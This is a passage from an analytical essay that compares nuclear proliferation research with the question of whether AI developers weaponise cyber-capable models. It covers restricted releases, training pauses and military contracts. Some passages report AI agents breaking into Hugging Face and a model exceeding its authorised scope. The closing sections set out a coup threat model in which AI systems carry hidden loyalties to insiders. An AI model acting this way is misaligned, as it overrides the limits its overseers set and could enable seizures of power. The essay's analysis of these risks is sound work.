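However, Miller also discusses other researchers' findings that some kinds of nuclear capability are associated with weapons. In a 2009 study, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire the bomb. Matthew Kroenig found the same for countries that had received sensitive assistance, which covers enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found the same for countries with greater latent capacity, which they scored from factors such as uranium deposits, metallurgists and chemical engineers.

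These findings and Miller's can both be true because each study measured a different capability. A cooperation agreement may involve only training or a small research reactor, and more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements specifically about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all appear in Miller's data as countries that pursued weapons without an energy programme. The same country can therefore be evidence for a link between agreements and weapons and against a link between power stations and weapons. Some of the five may have signed their agreements after they became interested in weapons, so neither result establishes causation.

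Kroenig's measure covers help that is much more directly related to building a weapon. A government that receives a bomb design has little use for it except to build a bomb, and it may have sought the help because it had already decided to build one. The association is useful to an exporter deciding whether to sell enrichment equipment, but it is weak evidence that acquiring the equipment makes a government want a bomb when it otherwise would not.

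Jo and Gartzke's score covers the broad scientific and industrial base. Fuhrmann and Tkach objected that it gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible capacity in 2001, although none of them could make bomb material. Even so, Jo and Gartzke's finding fits Miller's result that industrial capacity was a strong predictor. A country with engineers and heavy industry has a better chance of success, and may start a weapons programme for that reason. Miller thought it would be almost circular to test whether general nuclear knowledge is associated with having nuclear weapons, since nobody can build one without it.

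Miller proposes another reason for the difference. An energy programme gives a government more capability, but it also gives other countries a way to punish that government. Losing the fuel for its power stations could cripple a country's economy, whereas losing a training agreement would do little harm.

### How fear of the bomb limited its spread

Miller argues that two political effects offset the technical help an energy programme gives a country seeking a bomb. The programme draws attention, because it buys from foreign firms and has visible reactors that usually come under inspection. It also makes sanctions more damaging. When he wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country caught building a bomb would struggle to find another supplier.

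To test the first part, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. When the country had an energy programme, analysts underestimated its weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments and overestimated it in 48.1 per cent. When the country had no energy programme, they underestimated it in 51.5 per cent and overestimated it in 15.2 per cent. They were therefore correct about equally often, in 37 per cent of assessments with an energy programme and 33 per cent without. Energy programmes seem to have made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. However, governments choose what to declassify and may have kept their worst failures secret.

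Levite (2019), a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, describes a similar bias in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*. He argues that intelligence estimates and academic studies often attributed a desire for weapons to governments that had little or none. He thinks analysts gave too little weight to other possible motives for nuclear work, even when the work looked clearly military. If he is right, some of the countries that Miller counts as pursuing weapons were not doing so, and premise 3 is even weaker than it appears from Miller's figures. Suspicion may still have deterred undecided governments, but it also led to accusations against some innocent ones.

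From 1945 to 2000, countries pursuing nuclear weapons faced American non-proliferation sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme and in 8.9 per cent of the years when they did not.

A small example shows how these costs could cancel the technical benefit. Let *c* be the cost of building the weapon, *q* the chance of sanctions and *s* the harm they would do, so that the expected cost of going nuclear is

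*c* + *q* × *s*.

Suppose that building the weapon costs 100 units without an energy programme and 60 with one. Suppose also that *q*, the chance of sanctions, is 9 per cent without the programme and 29 per cent with it, roughly Miller's figures, and that sanctions would cost 50 units for a country without reactors but 150 for one that needs imported fuel. The expected cost is then 100 + 0.09 × 50 = 104.5 without the programme and 60 + 0.29 × 150 = 103.5 with it. The programme cuts the cost of building the weapon by 40 units but the total expected cost by only 1, so it gives the government hardly any more reason to build the weapon.

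Sweden's planners wanted a power programme that would produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But the reactors used heavy water supplied by the US, and using them for a bomb would have gone against the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 officials had also concluded that another type of reactor made more financial sense, but it needed enriched uranium from the US, which came with inspections. According to the historian Thomas Jonter, whom Miller quotes, the combined programme left Sweden dependent on American technology, which gave Washington leverage over Swedish plans for plutonium.

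Taiwan and South Korea began nuclear energy programmes in the 1970s, shortly after starting weapons programmes. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said the island had to accept American demands, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the US controlled the fuel. South Korea faced threats from both the US and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also relied on the US for military protection, so the fuel supply was only one of several pressures, and Miller acknowledges that friends of the US are easy cases for his theory.

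The mechanism failed where sanctions were absent or weak. The US did not threaten France with sanctions, and France acquired the bomb before American policy hardened in 1964. South Africa's leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid whether or not they gave up the bomb. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but the US waived them when it had other priorities. In each case, the energy programme helped the government move towards a weapon, as people commonly fear.

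A government could also avoid the mechanism by not building nuclear power stations. Israel and North Korea secretly built their first reactors for making plutonium. In 1983 the US Central Intelligence Agency could identify no weapons programme in Iraq and thought a future one would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a reactor. Iraq instead chose to enrich uranium in secret.

Miller calls the old belief that reactors would spread the bomb a partly self-defeating prophecy, because acting on it helped prevent it from coming true. American officials feared that reactors would lead to weapons, so they attached inspections and conditions to nuclear exports, which made that outcome less likely. On this view, critics are wrong to cite the many peaceful reactors as proof that the controls were unnecessary, because the controls helped keep those reactors peaceful.

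But the link between reactors and bombs would also be weak if most governments had never been much tempted to build bombs. Miller's models control for the main known causes of proliferation, but the countries that choose nuclear power may be less interested in weapons for some unmeasured reason. He also considered whether suppliers had kept reactors away from the most dangerous countries, which would make reactors look safer than they are. He found that they had succeeded only in Libya, which already had a weapons programme. The evidence about Sweden and Taiwan supports his mechanism for those countries, but nobody can say how many of the other governments would have built bombs without the controls.

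If controls kept states from building the bomb, weaker controls should lead to more weapons programmes. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, argue that nuclear exports give the US less leverage than they once did, because China, Russia and others offer better terms with fewer conditions. They also expect sanctions to lose force as countries find ways around them, and allies to trust American protection less. More weapons programmes in the coming decades would fit Miller's account, but would be hard to attribute to weaker controls alone, because Brewer and colleagues also think that the threats that make governments want a bomb are growing.

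### Hedging as a reason to stop short

A government may also get much of what it wants from the capability alone. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing technology, and argues that many leaders have tried to gain influence from it without building weapons. A 1978 document from Brazil's National Security Council said that the ability to make a bomb increased the country's bargaining power. Spanish officials reportedly saw their country's capability as a deterrent against countries in North Africa.

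Fuhrmann describes three ways this could work. A government can threaten to respond to an attack by building weapons, or by building and then using them. If it is very close to having a bomb, its enemies may also hesitate because they cannot be sure that it doesn't already have one. An official in Japan's defence ministry gave an example of the first threat when he said that a North Korean missile strike would probably lead Japan to start building nuclear weapons.

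Some statistical evidence suggests that hedging benefits countries. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that countries with latency were nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a military dispute in a given year, though they called the finding preliminary. For his book, Fuhrmann looked at pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and used their votes at the United Nations to measure how far their foreign policies agreed. After one rival acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology, agreement rose by 8 to 12 per cent if that country was not racing for a bomb, and fell by 10 to 32 per cent if it was. The effect therefore depended on the government's aims, which Fuhrmann had to judge in order to classify each country.

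This changes the calculation behind premise 3. A government that can already deter its neighbours with latency gains less from building a bomb, but it would still face the full expense and sanctions. Capability can therefore reduce the temptation to build. The government would also lose the advantages of restraint if it raced for the bomb.

Miller counts 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 of which had energy programmes. He thinks that Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, among others, would arguably have built bombs if not for American intelligence and pressure. Some of the 21 countries had no interest in weapons, while others were hedging, or keeping the option open. The hedgers' restraint is less reassuring, because a state may refrain for 50 years and then change its mind when an ally withdraws its protection, with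 much of the technical work already done.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

Biological weapons are a useful contrast to nuclear weapons, because the treaty that banned them had no inspectors and the civilian work created no dependence like the need for reactor fuel. The US had spent more than two decades developing biological agents, and it had finished weapons and a factory to produce the agents. In November 1969, before any treaty required it, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up its biological weapons and keep only defensive research. It then destroyed its stocks.

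The US had little to lose by this decision, so having the capability did not create a lasting temptation to keep the weapon. Many officials doubted the military value of biological weapons, and nuclear weapons already gave the US a more dependable way to deter an attack. Some also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Soviet Union had much the same capability but chose to develop the weapons. In the early 1970s, while joining the new treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but had no right to inspect the plant.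 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged the leak in 1992.

Soviet officials may also have misread the Americans. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had become more secret. Barnard and colleagues had feared in 1946 that suspicion would have this effect. Inspections in the US might have removed the excuse, but might not have changed the Soviet decision.

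The contrast supports Miller's mechanism only loosely. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since long before the treaty, and as a superpower it had less to fear from sanctions than Taiwan. Inspectors might not have stopped it. But civilian biology gave the programme cover without the scrutiny that a power reactor brought, so the Soviet government could expand it for years with few political consequences.

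### What applies to AI companies

None of these percentages estimates how likely AI developers are to weaponise a capability. Miller's 0.51 per cent is the chance that a government with a power programme would start a weapons programme in a given year, and governments did so mostly because they feared other governments or wanted prestige. A company would have different reasons, and it faces no equivalent of the inspections and supply conditions that helped to keep the nuclear rate low.

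Companies' history is also too short to estimate a rate from. Suppose ten developers had each held dangerous capabilities for three years and none had turned one into a weapon. Even if the true risk were 5 per cent a year for each company, there would be a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 per cent chance of seeing no cases in those 30 company-years. The absence of cases would therefore not show that the risk was low, since at 5 per cent a year about four in ten of these companies would weaponise a capability within a decade.

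Miller's mechanism may apply to AI developers better than his numbers do, because it requires only an actor with something to lose and someone likely to catch it. Many frontier developers depend on customers, investors and outside suppliers of advanced chips. A company caught preparing an attack could lose all of these, much as Taiwan could have lost its reactor fuel. But the likelihood of being caught is mostly missing, because foreign governments cannot see what a developer's staff ask a model to do, whereas they could see a reactor being built and count the fuel going into it.

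The nuclear exceptions suggest where the mechanism would fail even with better monitoring. The US waived its sanctions on Pakistan when other interests came first, and a government that wanted an AI weapon would probably not punish the company that supplied it. A secret state laboratory with no customers would have even less to lose than a company. It might also go undetected, as Iraq's hidden enrichment programme did, if monitors watched only commercial developers.

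## What AI developers have done with dangerous capabilities

Nobody has publicly identified a case of a frontier developer deliberately attacking someone with its own model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest cyber capabilities from most customers and delayed some of their own work. But leading American companies have withdrawn promises that limited military use or further development, and most of them now supply the US armed forces. Premise 3, that those who can build the weapon tend to build it, therefore looks weak if it covers only companies attacking people for their own purposes, but stronger if it also covers supplying a government.

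### Restricted releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without putting it on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it was not selling. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

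Anthropic then widened access in stages. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A successor, Mythos 5, became temporarily unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved the move and lifted export controls. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could buy Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $40 per million it generated. Anthropic also built Fable 5.2 on the same underlying model for broader release, with protections that block or limit its work in risky areas.

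OpenAI followed a similar plan with Astra. After testing with a small group, it intended to open the advanced cyber functions to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It expected the launch protections to obstruct legitimate users more than it ultimately wanted. Both companies therefore treated the restrictions as a stage in selling the capability, and neither promised to keep it off the market permanently.

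A restricted release is weak evidence about what the developer might do. A company that planned to attack others would also keep its best model away from customers, just as governments with nuclear weapons do not sell them. How the companies handled the flaws their models found is better evidence. An exploit usually stops working once the software's maker repairs the flaw, so anyone building an arsenal would keep the flaw secret. During one test, Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting both to V8's maintainers. Glasswing does this on a much larger scale. A company could still report some flaws and keep others secret, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

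### Pauses in training and a shelved model

OpenAI also interrupted its own research after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

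In early August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August. In September it again paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

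These pauses show that OpenAI would accept some delay when it doubted its control over a model. They are weaker evidence of what it would do with a powerful model that it could control. The pauses slowed the growth of the capability, but OpenAI never gave it up. OpenAI restarted the large run once the new requirements were in place, and by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Reasons for restraint apart from good will

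A developer can make money from a dangerous capability without attacking anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Banks and software companies would be unlikely to buy protection from a firm they suspected of breaking into their networks. A company can also vet customers and charge them for a capability it considers too risky to sell to everyone. By default, customers who use Mythos models must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which lets it look for misuse.

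The law gives companies another reason not to weaponise a dangerous capability. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers without authorisation, so staff who carried out an attack would risk prison. A serious incident could also bring new legislation. In August 2026 American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report posted by the Office of Representative Lieu.

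Employees matter too, because a frontier developer depends on a small number of people who could easily find other jobs. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist for limits like Anthropic's on military use (Fortune, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

Suppose that a developer earns $20 billion a year and that being caught in a deliberate attack would cost it half a year's revenue. If it thinks the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected loss is

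0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion,

without counting prison sentences. Most trade secrets would not be worth that much, but a rival's model weights might be. The incentive to behave is therefore strong but not unlimited, and it weakens if the company expects to escape detection.

The deterrent against carrying out an attack weakens much further when the company's own government wants it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The government would also protect the operation's secrecy, and the victims would mostly be foreign organisations that do not buy the company's products. If companies are tempted to weaponise their models, a government contract is more likely to tempt them than the chance to steal from a bank.

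### Promises that companies withdrew

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its usage policy's general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as a project with DARPA, the US military's research agency, to help secure open-source software.

Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge in February 2025, along with one about surveillance. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

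Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pause development if its protections were inadequate. In February 2026, version 3.0 ended that commitment for situations in which Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

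Google and Anthropic both justified their changes by pointing to rivals. This resembles the mutual suspicion that worried Barnard and colleagues in 1946, and it is a reason to expect one company's changes to encourage others to follow. But none of the three decisions created a weapon. OpenAI's example was defensive, and Anthropic's change concerned continuing to develop models, regardless of their use.

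The changes do weaken a common argument from restraint. A company may limit itself today because it gives up little by doing so, and it can remove the limit without asking anyone once it has more to lose by keeping it. A government that builds a power reactor under inspection cannot drop its limits as easily, because its fuel supplier can object.

### How the US military became a customer

In 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, a modest sum for a large developer. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked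 to the Chinese Communist Party.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. The defence department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

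The terms for these customers were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not intervene.

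Anthropic had therefore agreed to supply a model for offensive cyber operations before its dispute with the government began. Amodei's statement lists "cyber operations" among the department's uses of Claude, along with intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. He did not specify whether the cyber operations were offensive, so the public record shows that the department had permission to use Claude in cyberattacks, but not whether it did.

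### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

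Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. As an alternative, he raised the Defense Production Act, which might let the government compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally issued on 3 March.

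OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the same day as Trump's order. It defended the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) and added more language on surveillance on 2 March. The two companies' terms differed in ways that make it hard to say which were stricter.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms before the break | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
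| General permission | Specified uses, with two lasting prohibitions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Offensive cyber operations | Permitted | Not among the stated exclusions |
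| Company's oversight | No direct view of use | OpenAI runs its own filters in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |

OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce because it kept the model on cloud computers and could check use through its own filters. This is an advantage over a contract that the supplier cannot monitor. But the clause on weapons depends on rules outside the contract, some of which the department writes. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. It also argued that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement doesn't cover. This limit makes such a weapon less likely, although a drone with a dependable data link might not need to carry the model.

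On 2 March the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The rest of the department includes US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. Therefore, neither company's limits clearly ruled out cyberattacks on foreign networks, the use most relevant to the capabilities of Mythos and Astra.

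Other companies accepted similar terms. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight companies that have agreements to deploy their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, the department said companies in the deals it announced on 1 May had agreed to "any lawful use".

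### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond before acting. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and that the government was still discussing work with the company on Mythos.

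The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

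The majority's reasoning is very close to premise 4. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Lin, by contrast, looked for a reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not settle which approach is better in general.

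On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Department of War is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

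Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling of its award, because the penalty also affected its sales to defence contractors. In Miller's account of nuclear power, the risk of losing suppliers helped restrain governments from moving towards a bomb. Here, a government penalised a company for refusing certain military uses, so the incentive can instead push AI developers towards military work.

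MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief supporting Anthropic, in which 17 former officials predicted that companies would hesitate to adopt protections if any that the department disliked could lead to a designation. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company could still negotiate some limits, at least if it accepted the department's general wording. But the department now has many suppliers. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the May agreements, notes that the department wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. One company's refusal would then do little to keep a capability from the military, unless its model was much better than the others.

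### Chinese developers and military use

Evidence about Chinese companies is much thinner. Amodei wrote that some of the Chinese-linked firms Anthropic had cut off were on the US list of Chinese military companies, and that Anthropic had shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. If his account is right, Chinese state hackers wanted frontier capabilities, but he didn't say what Chinese developers have given them. He also had a reason to stress Anthropic's patriotism, because he was defending the company against the Pentagon.

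Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open model Llama for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. The military did not need Meta's consent or a Chinese developer's help. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. This allegation came from a rival government, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

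Chinese companies probably have less room to refuse than American ones. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, although the law alone does not show how often the state has used it. No Chinese developer is known to have sued the military over its terms. The lack of public disputes could mean that companies cooperate willingly, that they dare not object in public, or that the military mostly uses open models and its own laboratories.

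### Whether supplying a state counts as weaponisation

One answer is that holding a dangerous capability does lead developers to weaponise it, even on the narrower definition, which requires both readiness and purpose. Anthropic provided special models to national security customers on terms that allowed offensive cyber operations. If it adapted those models to help with such operations, it helped make them ready for use by a customer who had the purpose. The work would be lawful, but a company that lawfully makes missiles is still making weapons. Someone whose network is attacked will also care little whether the operator was a soldier or an employee of the developer.

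The other answer is that a company which sells a general-purpose tool to a government has not built a weapon. A model that summarises reports or plans supply routes does not assist a particular attack. Even if the contract permits use in attacks, the government chooses the target and decides whether to proceed, and it may never use the model this way. Governments may lawfully keep armed forces, which use software from thousands of companies. If supplying any of that software counted as weaponisation, the term would also cover companies that sell spreadsheet software, and it would not distinguish frontier AI developers from other software suppliers.

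The second answer is right about most of the known uses but much less convincing for models adapted to offensive cyber operations, because those models, unlike a spreadsheet, do some of the attacking themselves. Applying the narrower definition therefore requires more detail than the public has. An outsider would need to know what the developer changed for the military, which tools the military connected to the model, and what the military asked the model to do.

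The distinction also affects what premise 3 explains. Holdren claimed that a capability tempts its owner to build a weapon. In these cases the defence department asked for the capability, and the companies were tempted by money or by the chance to avoid punishment. A foreign official who worries about Astra could believe that OpenAI has no wish to attack anyone and still expect the US government to obtain an offensive version. That official would treat the developer and its home government together as the holder of the capability. The government already has targets, operators and a legal exemption for some kinds of hacking, so it is closer to a usable weapon than the company is.

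Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes this view more plausible, because it suggests that a company's ability to refuse depends on the legal system protecting it. He did not carry out the threat, and a court might have stopped him if he had tried.

### What the lack of known attacks can show

No developer is known to have deliberately attacked anyone with such a model, which is some evidence against the strong version of the argument, that capability makes weaponisation likely. If companies commonly used such models against their competitors as soon as they could, victims or former employees would probably have exposed at least one case by now. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against occasional or well-hidden attacks.

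The earlier example of ten developers over three years assumed that outsiders would learn of every case. Let *a* be the true chance that a company weaponises a capability in a given year, *s* the chance that outsiders would find out, and *N* the number of company-years. Treating each year as independent, the chance of seeing no known cases is

(1 − *a* × *s*)ᴺ.

With *a* at 5 per cent, *N* at 30 and every case visible to outsiders, the chance of seeing no cases was about 21 per cent. If outsiders would discover only one case in four, that chance rises to about 69 per cent, so seeing none would be the expected result. A true rate of 20 per cent a year would then produce the same public record as a rate of 5 per cent with every case visible.

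Thirty company-years is also too high a figure for the strongest cyber models. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If four companies had each held comparable models for nine months, that would be only three company-years. Even if every case were detected, and each company had a 20 per cent chance per year of weaponising its model, there would be a 51 per cent chance of seeing no cases in that time.

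The value of *s* depends on the kind of attack. Many organisations would investigate an attempt to shut down a power grid, but a competitor whose research was quietly stolen might never notice, or might blame a foreign government. The known break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a separate matter, because nobody appears to have ordered them.

Military use is even harder to observe. Senator Warren's office complained in July that the defence department had released no meaningful information about the contractual limits on its AI tools or how it used them. The developers may not know how the department uses their models either. If American operators had used Claude Gov to break into a foreign network, Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out.

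## Misuse by a few insiders, and harm that no one intended

An executive could misuse a company's models without colleagues knowing, and the models could attack someone when nobody at the company wanted them to. Neither case fits the argument from capability, in which a developer is one actor with one intent. An outsider who rightly judged the company to be peaceful would miss both dangers. Misuse by an executive is so far a forecast about much more capable AI, but attacks that nobody at the company wanted happened several times in 2026.

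### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in detail that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about leaders of frontier developers, heads of state and military officials.

Anyone who seizes power today needs help. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a general with perhaps a tenth of the army might succeed. The general captures the radio stations and announces that the senior commanders support him. If nobody contradicts him, other soldiers conclude that he has won and stay out of the way, even if most of them preferred the old government. But he still needs that tenth of the army, and afterwards civil servants and workers to keep the country running. In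 Ghana, a military government once became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Leaders who seize power need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. AI systems may come to surpass top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and may do physical work through robots.
3. Such systems could replace the people who might have refused.
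4. A few people could control these systems.

Conclusion: a small group could take power in a country where nobody could do so today.

Forethought describes three ways the fourth step might happen. The simplest is open loyalty. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson thinks this might be entirely legal in the US. The second is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly works for someone else. Forethought considers executives at a leading developer the most likely to arrange this, and warns that one generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next until it reached systems that an army had bought.

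The third way is exclusive access. A developer may have good reasons to keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public, but it may then restrict most of its own staff as well, while its chief executive demands unrestricted use. The restricted releases of 2026 reduced the danger from criminals, but much tighter restrictions could increase the danger from insiders. Forethought proposes sharing such capabilities with several trusted parties, because it thinks the risk of a coup is greatest when only one actor has them.

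### Why fewer helpers means a weaker check

This is a capability argument, but it works differently from Holdren's, in which governments are tempted because nuclear power makes a bomb cheaper. Here, the capability removes a check on people who may already want power. Forethought comes closer to Holdren's argument when it suggests that many leaders might be opportunists who would act only if they had a clear chance.

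A simple calculation shows how much the check depends on numbers. If a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *x* of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does so is

(1 − *x*)ⁿ.

With *x* at 5 per cent, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting past all of them. If AI systems replace 95 of the 100, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Real decisions are not independent. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so the human check can also fail all at once. But the calculation shows why replacing helpers could matter even if the remaining people were as honest as before.

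Premise 3, that those who can build the weapon tend to build it, is also easier to satisfy when applied to individuals. Suppose 20 people in the world had enough access to attempt a coup, and each had a 1 per cent chance of trying. The chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Almost all of the 20 would be trustworthy, and a study of how companies usually behave would reveal very little about the exception.

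### Whether rivals, soldiers or staff would stop it

Forethought acknowledges that its argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Open and hidden loyalties would also matter much less unless governments or armies had given such systems important jobs. Someone who doubts either development can reasonably reject the conclusion, at least for now.

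Rival developers might also keep one another in check, because a plotter's opponents could use models nearly as good. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but expects the number of leading projects to shrink because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead. The evidence from 2026 favours the objection, since several companies supplied the US military and open models were only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up its own development.

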